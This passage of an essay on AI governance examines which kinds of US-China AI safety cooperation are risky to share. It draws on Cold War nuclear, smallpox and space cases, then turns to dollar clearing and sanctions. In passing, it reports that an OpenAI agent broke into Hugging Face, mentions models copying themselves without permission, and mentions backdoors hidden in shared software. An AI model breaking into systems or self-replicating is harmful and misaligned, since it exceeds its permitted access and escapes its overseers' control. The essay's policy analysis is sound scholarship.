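Bucknall and his 21 co-authors, all from Western universities, think tanks and research organisations, examined these problems in the most detail. They started by noting that scientists in rival countries already work together. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the main foreign partner of American researchers on AI safety, although most American papers on the subject have no foreign co-author. Under existing controls, scientists are supposed to check their partners against sanctions lists and look up whether they need an export licence. Few of these controls deal with the details of a particular technology, so they give little help in judging which kinds of safety research are risky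 to share.

Bucknall and colleagues consider four risks:

- The work may advance the most capable AI systems everywhere. For example, developers train models on people's ratings of their answers partly to make them safer, but this also makes them more useful.
- It may help the rival more than oneself, through the results or through the knowledge and equipment that the partners share.
- It may expose secrets about something other than AI, such as weak points in a country's digital infrastructure.
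- It may give the rival a chance to do deliberate harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in jointly written software.

The risk of helping the rival more corresponds to the gap in Grieco's formula between the rival's gain and the state's own. Exposing secrets can widen this gap if one side has more to reveal, and sabotage can turn a state's own gain into a loss. General progress in AI doesn't necessarily create a gap, but a government that hoped to be the only one to make that progress may still object.

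The study then rates each risk for four areas of research. Verification covers methods for checking claims about AI systems and the computers that run them. Protocols are agreed procedures and best practices. Infrastructure is the shared software and computing power that researchers use. Evaluations test what models can do and how safe they are.

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Allows deliberate harm |
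|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that protocols and verification are easier areas for rivals to cooperate on than evaluations and infrastructure. Their ratings make protocols the safest area and infrastructure the riskiest, though they do not rank the areas within each pair. They do not recommend avoiding the harder areas, and they leave the benefits of cooperation for others to assess.

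Protocols suit cooperation between rivals because writing down best practice mostly requires what everyone already knows. Governments could agree on what counts as an AI incident and who should be told, or on how dangerous a model must be before its developer has to act. They could also agree on general standards for protecting a model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it, while keeping their own security measures secret. The United States and China have already taken part in joint reviews of the science, such as the 2024 interim report on the safety of advanced AI, to which 30 countries contributed.

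The same study warns that protocols, the area with the least risk to national security, may also be the hardest to keep out of politics, because governments and companies use standards to promote their own interests. It gives the example of telecommunications standards that Chinese organisations pushed through an international body and that China then applied to foreign companies in its market. However, it describes such misuse as an exception and says that the most influential standards bodies still work well.

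Verification is fairly suitable for cooperation between rivals because it confirms a specific claim, which usually reveals less than an open-ended investigation. An investigator might try to find out what data a developer used to train a model, while a verifier would check only whether the developer had used a named set of data. If both sides choose in advance which claims to check, they can avoid most surprises. The equipment and inspections still pose risks. To design a device that records how much computing power a developer uses, engineers may need to know a lot about the other country's chips, and inspectors in a data centre may notice how its owners protect it. A partner could also hide a flaw in the device and use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest reducing that danger by publishing the designs and paying outsiders who find faults.

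This rating applies mainly to research on verification. Two countries could develop a good way to count the chips in a data centre and still refuse to let each other's inspectors use it. They would want verification most when they distrusted each other, but then even a small accidental disclosure might seem too much. Some of the methods also barely exist. For example, mathematical proofs that software meets its specification do not yet work for language models.

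Infrastructure is the riskiest area for cooperation because it has so many uses. A shared computing cluster for safety experiments could also train dangerous models, and a partner might plant a backdoor in it. Governments might also have to reveal how their existing national systems work in order to connect them to the cluster. However, partners can monitor a shared cluster more easily than a secret one. General software for running tests, such as the British institute's *Inspect* or Singapore's *Project Moonshot*, probably reveals little sensitive information.

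The risk of cooperating on evaluations depends even more on their subject. Testing whether a model produces false or biased statements requires no military knowledge, and foreign partners can help test models in their own languages. Researchers could also work together on making tests more reliable, for instance by detecting when a model has seen the questions during training. Testing for biological or cyber weapons carries most of the risk. The ratings for evaluations therefore average some nearly harmless work with some that governments would probably refuse to share. The study dates from 2025, before OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face, and governments may now consider cyber tests more sensitive than the ratings suggest.

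The ratings are informed people's judgements rather than measurements. No Chinese institution took part, and Beijing might judge differently. For example, an exchange of tests for politically sensitive content, which Western researchers would find harmless, might alarm the Communist Party. But the reasons behind the ratings seem sound, and they agree fairly well with Powell's view that governments should worry most where a gain is easy to turn into force.

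### Exchanges that survive a high k

A government with a high k should still accept an exchange if neither side learns much that it could use against the other. Common definitions, forms for reporting accidents, and reviews of published science and of each other's testing rules all meet this condition. So does joint work on making tests reliable, if the partners practise on harmless subjects. Verification also meets it if the two sides can limit what inspectors see, though so far this has been hard to do in practice.

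Some safety techniques should pass even though they help the rival a great deal. If an American laboratory found a reliable way to stop models from copying themselves without permission, the United States would benefit from Chinese developers using it, because a runaway Chinese model could damage American computers too. V would then rise along with W. The United States shared the basic design of a lock for nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s for much the same reason. A technique that also made models considerably more capable would be the exception.

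Rivals would refuse most exchanges of test questions about biological weapons, the best methods for eliciting a model's capabilities, lists of unrepaired security flaws and access to unreleased models. Technology might make a few of these exchanges acceptable. Bucknall and colleagues mention early experiments with secure computing environments that let one party test a model without revealing the test data. If such a system worked and both governments trusted it, the gap between their gains might shrink enough for them to accept. But each side would still learn the scores, and scores on cyber attack tests have military value.

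The second premise therefore holds for the most dangerous tests but not for most rules and definitions. Specialists also cannot decide alone what is safe to share, because someone who knows about weapons and foreign armies has to make that judgment and review it as models improve. Within those limits, officials could work much as bank supervisors do.

The limits would exclude much of what safety testers most want to know. For example, the United States and China could agree that every developer must test whether its models can help with biological weapons, while each country kept its test questions secret. Neither could then be sure that the other's questions were hard enough.

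## Technical cooperation between enemies in other fields

During the Cold War, American and Soviet specialists worked together on reactor safety, smallpox and locks for nuclear weapons while their armed forces prepared to destroy each other's cities. This cooperation tests the second premise, because it should not have happened if technocratic insulation always fails once governments treat a subject as a matter of national security. Space is a contrary case, because in 2011 Congress barred NASA from most work with China.

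### Nuclear operators after Chernobyl

Civilian nuclear power has technical links to nuclear weapons. The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in April 1986 was a type that Soviet engineers had developed from reactors for making weapons plutonium. Its fallout crossed much of Europe and turned voters against nuclear power in countries whose own reactors were working normally. According to WANO's *Safety is everyone's business*, the companies and state bodies that ran the world's reactors concluded that an accident at one plant harmed all of them.

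In May 1989, nuclear plant operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow. Nearly all the operators, from 31 countries, came to sign its charter, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global Nuclear Safety Group Forms*. Lord Marshall, who ran Britain's state electricity generator, told them it was "sad that we have needed accidents to persuade us".

WANO's main tool is peer review. Experts from other operators visit a plant, study how its staff run it and report to the operator. If the operator ignores the report, WANO sends further visitors and may finally confront the company's board, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Cooperation in Nuclear Power*. In WANO's first two years, staff from every Soviet nuclear plant visited plants in the West, and Western staff visited every Soviet plant. The first peer review took place at Paks in Hungary in 1992,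 according to WANO's *Our history*. By the end of 2009 reviewers had visited every commercial nuclear plant in the world, including those in China.

WANO's reviewers examined how people ran a plant, but not its design or location. This limit kept commercial and military secrets out of the exchange, but it also excluded one of the main causes of the Chernobyl accident, the reactor's design. The reactor was unstable at low power, and inserting its control rods could briefly speed up the reaction they were meant to stop. After a tsunami flooded the backup generators at Fukushima in 2011, WANO admitted to "gaps" in its work and extended its reviews to some questions of design.

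The Soviet state owned the Soviet plants, so their operators could not have joined WANO against the government's wishes. WANO was therefore less independent of politicians than it first seems. Contacts between the US and Soviet governments depended even more on their leaders. *Melting Ice with the Peaceful Atom*, a history by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), says that the two countries exchanged information on reactor safety until the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, and resumed discussions only after President Ronald Reagan met the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in 1985.

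Even after Chernobyl, not all the specialists wanted to cooperate. An NRC team that toured Soviet plants in March 1987 found its hosts reluctant to discuss a formal agreement. In Washington, military representatives strongly opposed the talks. One officer stood on a chair at a meeting and told the other officials they were ruining their grandchildren's lives. Reagan and Gorbachev jointly called for an agreement that December, and officials signed one four months later. It created ten working groups on subjects such as regulation, plant operation and radiation protection.

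Here the leaders overcame the objections of their own armed forces and the hesitation of some specialists. The second premise, by contrast, is that leaders take a subject away from specialists who would otherwise cooperate.

WANO has since survived a war between the governments of two of its members. Russian forces seized the Chernobyl site in February 2022. On 31 March, WANO's board moved Ukraine's main nuclear operator from its Moscow centre to its Paris centre, according to Interfax's *World Association of Nuclear Operators transfers all Ukrainian NPPs to Paris Center* (2022). The closed Chernobyl plant also left the Moscow centre, complaining that the centre had never condemned the attack. But it stayed in WANO and said it would continue to exchange experts, according to Chornobyl NPP's *ChNPP changes its affiliation to the WANO Paris Centre*.

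WANO's Moscow centre still reviews Russian plants. It sent 13 people to a floating nuclear power station for two weeks, according to World Nuclear News' *Peer review of floating nuclear plant*. *In Nuclear Organisations, Russia Continues to Wield Outsized Influence*, from the British defence institute RUSI, argues that Russia should remain in bodies that deal with nuclear safety because an accident in one country can affect others, but that other members should review how much power Russia has in those bodies. WANO was able to keep both Russia and Ukraine partly because it had several regional centres and could place the two countries in different ones.

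### Smallpox

In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, asked the World Health Organization (WHO) to eradicate smallpox. The Soviet Union had recently returned to the organisation after boycotting it for most of a decade. Member governments adopted his plan in 1959 but paid for little of it until 1967, when the WHO began a larger campaign under an American epidemiologist, D. A. Henderson. President Lyndon Johnson had promised American support in 1965.

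In 1967 smallpox was still killing perhaps two million people a year. The Soviet Union gave the eradication campaign well over a billion doses of freeze-dried vaccine, which kept for a long time in hot countries. The United States provided money and epidemiologists, especially in West and Central Africa. Laboratories in Moscow and Atlanta both examined specimens from patients. The campaign continued through the Vietnam War and the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia, and the last person to catch smallpox naturally fell ill in Somalia in October 1977.

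Throughout these years the Soviet armed forces were also developing smallpox as a weapon. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons programme who moved to the United States in 1992, later wrote that the military used an especially deadly strain that Soviet scientists had obtained in India while helping to fight the disease there. In 1971 smallpox infected ten people in the Soviet city of Aralsk and killed three. The government did not tell the WHO. Decades later, a Soviet general said that a weapons test had caused the outbreak.

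Joseph Grieco's worry about relative gains was justified in this case, because eradicating smallpox led countries to stop vaccinating, which made the Soviet weapon more dangerous. Even so, refusing to take part would have been a serious mistake for the United States. Americans no longer had to vaccinate every child or worry about travellers bringing in the disease, and the campaign saved millions of lives elsewhere.

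Smallpox is a weaker test of the second premise than reactor safety. Health ministries ran the vaccination campaign and treated it as public health. The virus was a security matter mainly in weapons laboratories, and the Soviet government lied to keep the weapons work separate from the campaign. The case does show that rivals can work together on the civilian side of a subject that also has a military side, and that doctors can cooperate sincerely for twenty years without learning what their colleagues' government is doing.

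### Locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. American officials first wanted such locks for weapons at allied bases in Europe. Around 1960 the United States kept many nuclear weapons there, often with few guards, and a foreign officer or a rogue soldier might have used one without permission. In May 1962 President John F. Kennedy received a memorandum, included in the Executive Office of the President's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), with options for installing the locks at these bases. In June he ordered a crash programme.

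The United States had a reason to want locks on Soviet weapons too, because a Soviet officer who fired a missile without orders would have been at least as dangerous to Americans as an American officer who did. The administration wanted Moscow to hear about the American locks, and in December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described them in a public speech in Michigan.

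Accounts differ on how much Washington disclosed. Bucknall and colleagues write that it shared "basic designs". The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who published a study of such transfers in 2024, says it disclosed only the general concept of the lock. His version is more likely, because American law made the design of nuclear weapons secret and a public speech could hardly have included it. The Soviet Union later fitted its own locks, but nobody has established how much the American example influenced this.

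The idea was easy to share because the early locks were simple. An American could explain what a lock did without revealing how the bomb worked. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) summarises Ding as saying that more complex safety technology needs close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risks exposing secrets when it explains the details.

Earlier contact between American and Soviet experts also helped, according to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025). The lack of such contact hindered later cooperation on the locks with China and Pakistan, though conditions otherwise tended to favour it. American officials also feared that Pakistan would keep its weapons closer to readiness if it had better control over them, which could have increased the overall danger. So the United States withheld the technology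 from Pakistan, a country it had no plans to fight, even though it had earlier told its main enemy, the Soviet Union, about the locks.

Few AI safety techniques are as easy to separate from the technology they protect. For example, researchers study the internal workings of models to check whether the models are safe, but RAND notes that in a few cases their discoveries have inspired more efficient designs. Those designs would be especially useful to Chinese developers, who have trouble buying advanced chips. Like Bucknall and colleagues, RAND therefore considers procedures safer to exchange. American officials might learn from China about incident reporting, which all three Chinese AI regulations in force when RAND wrote required in some form.

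### The Wolf Amendment

In October 2010 NASA's administrator, Charles Bolden, visited China to explore cooperation in human spaceflight. Six months later Congress stopped the effort with a clause in a spending law. Its sponsor, Frank Wolf, a Republican congressman from Virginia, was worried about Chinese spying and human rights abuses. He chaired the subcommittee that wrote NASA's budget, which put him in a strong position to get the clause passed.

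The Wolf Amendment forbids NASA and the White House science office to spend money on bilateral work with the Chinese government or Chinese-owned companies unless Congress authorises it. Congress has kept renewing the amendment and has added an exemption for NASA projects. Before starting one, NASA must consult the FBI and then certify to Congress that the project will not transfer technology or data that matters to national or economic security, or include officials directly involved in human rights abuses.

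The ban's effects went beyond secret technology. In 2011 Congress's auditors found that the White House science office had broken the law by spending about $3,500 on meetings with Chinese officials. In 2013 NASA staff, afraid of breaking the law, turned Chinese scientists away from a conference on planets around other stars. Several Western astronomers announced a boycott, Wolf himself said the law did not apply to such a conference, and NASA reversed the decision.

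NASA and the Chinese space agency still cooperated on safety in early 2021, when both had spacecraft orbiting Mars. They exchanged data on the spacecraft's orbits to reduce the risk of a collision.

Sensitive technology cannot fully explain the ban. Rockets and missiles share much of their technology, yet American and Soviet crews docked their spacecraft in orbit in 1975, and NASA continued to run the International Space Station with Russia after 2022. Planets around other stars have no military value. The difference was that members of Congress distrusted China in particular and controlled the budget.

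Rivalry can also end official cooperation when no law forbids it. In 2016 China and the United States opened a joint centre outside Beijing to improve the protection of nuclear materials. Strategic competition has since derailed official engagement on the subject, according to NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works on nuclear dangers. Experts from both countries met at the centre in July 2026, but only unofficially. Nuclear theft threatens both governments, and they could discuss fences and guards without revealing much about their weapons. This failure therefore supports the second premise better than the Wolf Amendment does.

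### Comparing the cases

| Case | Political authorisation | Sensitivity of the information | Shared danger | Legal bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WANO | Operators founded it; the Soviet state had to consent | Fairly low: operating practice, not design | High: one accident hurts the whole industry | Export controls on reactor technology, but no ban on exchanges |
| Smallpox | Governments voted for it; Johnson pledged American support | Low for vaccine, high for dangerous strains | Severe in poor countries, smaller in the two rivals | None on vaccination |
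| Weapon locks | The Kennedy administration chose to disclose the idea | Low for the idea, very high for the details | Very high: an unauthorised launch could start a war | Secrecy law protected weapon designs |
| NASA and China | NASA's leaders were interested; Congress refused | High for rockets, low for much of the science | Limited, mainly collisions | Ban on bilateral work, with a narrow exemption |

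All three successes had political consent, which the failure lacked, at least from Congress. The specialists in the successes also exchanged mostly harmless information, but the astronomers' experience in 2013 showed that this was not enough by itself. The partner was the Soviet Union in the three successes and China in the failure. Four cases cannot show which of these factors mattered most.

Sensitive information does not always prevent cooperation either. In 1988 American scientists measured the force of a nuclear explosion at the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, and Soviet scientists did the same in Nevada. Each side let enemy specialists bring instruments to one of its most secret places. Bucknall and colleagues say this Joint Verification Experiment helped advance arms control agreements. But the two governments had negotiated the visits in detail, so the specialists had far less freedom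 than bank supervisors have in Basel.

### Do durable regimes follow disasters?

Shared danger seems to help rivals cooperate, so some people expect governments to cooperate on AI once something has gone badly wrong. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) make the most developed version of this argument in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the British policy institute Chatham House. They think rivalry between Washington and Beijing makes binding agreements on AI close to impossible at present, but that a crisis could change this by making inaction more damaging and allowing leaders to overrule the people who normally block agreements. Their examples include Chernobyl and the 2008 financial crisis, which also brought China into the Basel Committee.

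They compare the financial crisis with COVID-19 and with WannaCry, malicious software that infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day in 2017. In their view, a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules if it hurts all the major powers about equally and has an obvious cause. It also helps if people accept the authority of experts in the field and institutions are ready to act. The financial crisis met these conditions. In the pandemic, by contrast, governments argued about where the virus came from and competed for vaccines, and the WHO could not make them follow its advice.

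These conditions are plausible, but all three cases began with a crisis, so comparing them cannot show that lasting rules need one. A fair test would also include agreements that governments reached without a disaster, and some exist. No sudden catastrophe led Zhdanov to propose eradicating smallpox, and the United States described its locks before anyone had fired a nuclear weapon without permission. One of Wilkinson and colleagues' own examples is the 2016 agreement to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerant gases. Diplomats had drafted it years earlier, and governments adopted it when politics allowed rather than after an accident.

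Disasters that did not lead to lasting rules also count against the argument. The Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, failed even though it came less than a year after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reports a study in which Boudreaux and colleagues contrast this failure with the relative success of the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. That treaty came 23 years after the bombings, though memories of the Cuban missile crisis probably helped.

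WannaCry is also weak evidence. It led Britain to reorganise its response to cyber attacks, but Wilkinson and colleagues accept that it produced little international governance. They credit it with clarifying that states should not attack hospitals and similar infrastructure, but governments at the United Nations had already worked out that norm by 2015.

The history of reactor safety suggests that an accident is more likely to increase cooperation between rivals when their leaders are already willing to cooperate. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, American operators set up their own peer review body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. It later became the model for the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), but WANO was not founded for another ten years, and Soviet-American exchanges stopped within months of the accident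 because of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. By the time of the Chernobyl accident in 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev had already restarted talks, and the accident gave them a reason to cooperate more.

Chernobyl also does not fit the proposed conditions well. The harm was very unequal, and everyone knew the reactor was Soviet. Countries still cooperated, partly because Soviet scientists gave foreign experts a fairly frank account of the accident at a meeting in Vienna that August. An AI disaster would probably also begin with one country's model. If a Chinese model shut down American hospitals, Congress might well demand sanctions before joint testing, unless Beijing was as open about what had happened as the Soviet scientists were. The incidents with AI agents in 2026 mostly involved American models and American victims, so they do not show how a government would respond to harm from a rival's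 model.

Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to prepare in advance by drafting agreements, deciding who has authority in an emergency and building contacts between experts. Those preparations would be useful after a disaster, but also after a change of president or a good summit, so the advice does not depend on the claim that agreement needs a crisis.

### Remembered successes

Successful cooperation between enemies is easier to find than failed attempts. WANO and the NRC have written histories of their successes, but officials who dropped an idea after one discouraging meeting had little reason to write about it. Suppose American officials proposed ten exchanges with a rival and three went ahead. If historians know about all three but only one of the seven failures, cooperation will seem to have worked three times in four rather than three times in ten.

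Ding's research partly avoids this problem because he also examined transfers that did not happen. Even so, most of the evidence comes from the Cold War, when the two main enemies traded little with each other. American companies now compete with Chinese ones for the same customers, which gives them another reason to oppose sharing.

This bias makes it impossible to say how often such cooperation succeeds. But the second premise, as worded, is that insulation fails whenever a subject becomes a security matter, and one clear exception refutes that, no matter how it was found.

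### Amending the premise

The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) is the clearest exception. Political leaders decided whether Soviet and Western experts could meet, but then largely left engineers to inspect one another's plants. The second premise does not distinguish between political control of the decision to cooperate and political control of the daily work.

It is right, though, that once security was at stake, specialists could not keep a channel open against their leaders' wishes, and Congress could close one that an agency's leaders wanted. A more accurate premise would be that once governments treat a subject as a matter of national security, specialists from rival states can cooperate only with political permission, within limits on what they may share, and for as long as no law forbids it.

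This wording no longer rules out Basel-style cooperation with China on AI. Such cooperation depends on whether leaders in Washington and Beijing want it, whether they can keep dangerous information out of it, and whether Congress allows American officials to take part.

Such permission is much less secure than a seat on the Basel Committee, because leaders can withdraw it for reasons unrelated to the subject. American and Soviet reactor experts lost about six years of contact because of the war in Afghanistan, and resumed it only months before Chernobyl.

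## Financial sanctions and dollar clearing as instruments of coercion

A seat on the Basel Committee does not protect a country's banks from American sanctions. In July 2012, two months after the Federal Reserve let China's largest bank buy a bank in the United States, the US Treasury ordered American banks to cut off the Bank of Kunlun, a smaller Chinese bank that had handled hundreds of millions of dollars for Iranian banks. Payments between countries are the part of finance that fits least well with the view of Ian Bremmer's Eurasia Group, which holds up finance as a model for AI because it thinks finance operates largely above geopolitics.

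### How a network becomes a weapon

Farrell and Newman (2019) explain in *Weaponized Interdependence* how networks that businesses built for efficiency can become tools of coercion. They define weaponized interdependence as a state's use of its control over central points in a global network to watch or coerce others.

The theory starts with why networks form hubs. Connecting 100 banks directly to one another takes 4,950 links, but connecting each of them to one hub takes only 100. A new bank will usually join the hub that already has the most members, which makes that hub more useful to the next bank. Once a hub is large, even a better rival has to persuade many members to move at once, and few want to go first.

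In the early 1970s the New York bank now called Citibank developed its own messaging system. Other American and European banks did not want to depend on it, so in 1973 they founded SWIFT, a cooperative through which banks send one another payment instructions. They put its headquarters near Brussels to avoid the rivalry between London and New York. In 1997 the European Commission ruled that SWIFT had a monopoly and must open its network more widely, which made even more institutions dependent on it. By 2016 it carried more than 6.5 billion messages a year for some 11,000 institutions.

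A government with power over a hub can use it to gather information and can stop others from using it. Farrell and Newman call the first the "panopticon effect", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where a few guards could watch every inmate, and the second the "chokepoint effect".

In 1992 the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) asked SWIFT for records to help trace illegal money. SWIFT refused, arguing that it only carried messages, as a telephone company does. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury demanded the records by subpoena. SWIFT could hardly resist, because it kept a copy of its data in Virginia. Newspapers revealed the secret programme in 2006. Many European politicians protested, but their governments eventually accepted it in return for a share of the intelligence.

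This power goes further than the market power Beth Simmons and Daniel Drezner described, because a country that controls a hub can also interfere in trade between two other countries. Anne-Marie Slaughter expected networks to help officials achieve more together, whereas Farrell and Newman stress that networks give some states power over others.

Farrell and Newman argue that a state can use a hub in this way only if it has legal or physical control over the hub and domestic institutions that can make use of that control. The European Union has legal power over SWIFT but no equivalent of the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the US Treasury office that administers sanctions, so it has found financial coercion harder to organise. The United States had the legal power and the agencies to collect information from its internet companies. But it had few laws for ordering them to cut other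 countries off, and several presidents believed an open internet served American interests.

The theory explains persuasively who can coerce whom, but Farrell and Newman examined only two networks in detail and acknowledge that the theory does not apply everywhere. The oil market, for example, has so many buyers and sellers that no single hub controls it.

### A dollar payment from Turkey to India

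Dollar clearing means settling dollar payments between banks, mostly through accounts and systems in the United States. Suppose a clothing maker in Istanbul agrees to pay a mill in India $1 million for cotton yarn. The clothing maker's bank keeps its dollars in an account at Bank A in New York, and the mill's bank has an account at Bank B, also in New York. These are called correspondent accounts.

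1. The importer asks its bank in Istanbul to pay. The bank takes $1 million from the importer's dollar account, or sells it the dollars for lira.
2. The Istanbul bank sends a SWIFT message asking Bank A to pay $1 million into the Indian bank's account at Bank B, for the mill.
3. Bank A compares the names in the message with American sanctions lists. If it finds no match, it takes $1 million from the Turkish bank's account.
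4. Bank A pays Bank B through one of two systems, CHIPS or Fedwire.
5. Bank B adds $1 million to the Indian bank's account and tells the Indian bank, usually by SWIFT.
6. The Indian bank pays the mill, in dollars or in rupees.

SWIFT carries payment instructions between banks but does not move the money. FFIEC's *Risks Associated with Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing*, part of a manual for American bank examiners, calls it "a messaging infrastructure, not a payments system". A bank without SWIFT could in principle send its instructions by email or telephone, though few banks would want to act on them.

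CHIPS, a private system with 42 participants, settled about $2 trillion on an average day in 2025, according to The Clearing House's *CHIPS® Network Volume and Value Statistics* (2026). It offsets payments against one another, so banks need less money to settle them. If Bank A owes Bank B $100 million and Bank B owes Bank A $90 million, Bank A can settle both debts by paying $10 million. Fedwire, which the Federal Reserve runs, moves the full amount of each payment between the banks' accounts at the Federal Reserve. It settles more than $4.7 trillion a day on average, according to a Federal Reserve statement carried by Business Wire. If the Turkish and Indian banks had accounts at the same New York bank, it could settle the payment by changing the two balances in its own books.

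American law applies at step 3 whichever route the money takes, because Bank A must obey it. If the mill belongs to someone whose property the Treasury has blocked, Bank A must freeze the $1 million, and nobody can get it back without OFAC's permission. Under some sanctions programmes, Bank A instead refuses the payment and returns the money. A Turkish company and an Indian company can therefore lose money for breaking an American rule, even if their trade is legal in both countries.

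For many years banks could hide the names from Bank A. The Istanbul bank would send the full details directly to the Indian bank and ask Bank A only to move $1 million from one bank to another. In 2009 the banking industry introduced a message format for these "cover payments" that had to include the names of the payer and the payee. According to FDIC (2024), American regulators expected banks to use it so that the bank in the middle could screen for sanctions and watch for suspicious activity. In late 2025 banks replaced the format with one that carries the same details.

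Banks can settle some dollar payments outside the United States. A system in Hong Kong, for instance, settles them on the books of the British bank HSBC. But HSBC needs access to dollar clearing in New York, so it also screens for parties under American sanctions.

### Primary and secondary sanctions

Primary sanctions bind American people and companies, as well as foreigners who bring a forbidden deal into the United States. If the Turkish bank knew that the mill belonged to a blocked Iranian company but hid this from Bank A, prosecutors could charge the Turkish bank with causing an American bank to break the law.

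Secondary sanctions penalize foreign firms for dealing with a sanctioned party, even when the deal has no US connection. If a Turkish bank paid a sanctioned mill in euros through Frankfurt, no American bank would take part, but the Treasury could still tell American banks to close the Turkish bank's accounts.

The threat of losing access to dollar clearing is powerful because most international banks earn far more from dollar business than from any sanctioned country. Suppose a bank earns $20 million a year from trade with Iran and $2 billion from business that needs dollars. If the Iranian trade adds more than a 1 per cent chance each year of losing a year's dollar earnings, the bank is better off without it. The US Treasury can therefore deter many banks by punishing a few of them.

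### BNP Paribas

The largest sanctions penalty was for violating primary sanctions. In June 2014 BNP Paribas, France's biggest bank, agreed to plead guilty to moving more than $8.8 billion through the American financial system for Sudanese, Iranian and Cuban clients between 2004 and 2012. About $6.4 billion was for Sudan. Staff had removed clients' names from payment messages so that banks in New York would not recognise them. The bank paid almost $9 billion, slightly more than the amount it had moved. New York State's financial regulator also barred it for a year from clearing dollars for some of its businesses, mainly in oil and gas.

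French and European law had allowed much of this business. President François Hollande wrote to President Barack Obama that the penalty under discussion was disproportionate. Obama said publicly that American presidents do not meddle in prosecutions. Because American prosecutors and regulators were insulated from the president, France had nobody to bargain with. This counts against the idea that technocratic insulation mainly serves cooperation.

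### Iran in 2012 and 2018

In January 2012 a group of former American officials publicly accused SWIFT of helping Iran finance its nuclear programme. In February the Senate Banking Committee approved a proposal that would let the government punish SWIFT if it continued to serve Iranian banks. In March the European Union, which had its own fears about the nuclear programme, banned SWIFT from serving the Iranian banks on its sanctions list. SWIFT disconnected them, which its chief executive called "an extraordinary and unprecedented step".

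Other measures came into force at about the same time. Congress had threatened foreign banks that dealt with Iran's central bank, and in July the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil. Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to about 1.1 million in 2013. Nobody can say how much of this fall was due to Iran's exclusion from SWIFT. But Iran's negotiators made the lifting of sanctions a central demand, and the 2015 agreement, which limited Iran's nuclear work, let its banks return to SWIFT.

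In May 2018 President Donald Trump withdrew from that agreement. European governments wanted to preserve it, and the European Union forbade its companies to obey the renewed American sanctions. Most large companies obeyed the sanctions anyway. The French oil company Total, for instance, gave up a large gas project in Iran. In November SWIFT suspended Iranian banks again, although no European law required it to. SWIFT said it was protecting the stability of the financial system.

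This only partly fits the theory of weaponized interdependence. Farrell and Newman expected the United States to struggle to use SWIFT against united European opposition, because SWIFT is in Belgium. But large banks own SWIFT and sit on its board, and they need access to dollar clearing in New York. Legal control over a hub may therefore matter less than what the hub's owners could lose elsewhere.

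Britain, France and Germany set up a company in 2019 to keep trade with Iran going without dollars. It completed one transaction, for medical goods, and its owners decided to close it in 2023.

### Russia's reserves and China's banks

Within days of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union and several other governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, nearly half the total. A central bank keeps reserves to support its currency and pay for imports in an emergency. Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for other institutions, had by far the largest share of the frozen reserves. Only about $5 billion was in the United States.

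So this was largely a European chokepoint. Russia had sold most of its dollar reserves after the Western sanctions over Crimea in 2014, and by the start of 2022 only about a tenth of its reserves were in dollars. It had moved partly into euros, which gave no protection once the European Union joined the freeze. Russia could still use the gold in its own vaults, and Western governments could not directly freeze its yuan.

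The governments reduced the damage to their own economies. They removed seven Russian banks from SWIFT in March 2022 but left Gazprombank connected because European companies paid for Russian gas through it.

Chinese companies then sold Russia many of the goods it could no longer get from the West. On 22 December 2023 President Joe Biden authorised the Treasury to cut off any foreign bank that handled significant transactions for Russia's military industry. Large Chinese banks and some small ones started to delay or refuse payments from Russia, including those in yuan. The threat reduced trade even though the Treasury had not punished any Chinese bank under the order. In March 2024 China's exports to Russia were almost 16 per cent lower than a year earlier, their first fall since mid-2022.

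But the effect faded as traders went through middlemen, small regional banks and other countries. The threat made trade slower and more expensive, but China's exports to Russia over the whole of 2024 were still about 4 per cent higher than in 2023.

### Sanctions that hurt but do not persuade

Critics of sanctions argue that governments rarely give in to them. A well-known study of 115 cases counted 40 as successes, but when the political scientist Robert Pape re-examined it in 1997, he accepted only 5. He concluded that in most of the other 35, the target had not given in or military force explained the result. His standard was strict, and both counts tend to leave out cases in which a threat worked before anyone imposed sanctions, as when Chinese banks withdrew in early 2024.

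Iran's case only partly supports the critics. Iran made large concessions in 2015, when a united group of great powers offered to lift sanctions in return. After 2018 it again lost much of its oil income but did not accept stricter terms. By April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, compared with the 2015 agreement's limit of 3.67 per cent. Financial pressure was severe both times, so the great powers' unity and their offer to lift sanctions probably explain much of the difference in Iran's response.

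Freezing Russia's reserves did not make Russia withdraw from Ukraine either, though it deprived the government of money it could have used in the war. Banks have given in much more reliably than governments, because a bank can lose most of its foreign business in a day. Governments may care more about territory or a weapons programme than about trade, and they can make ordinary people bear much of the cost.

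### Do sanctions drive countries away from the dollar?

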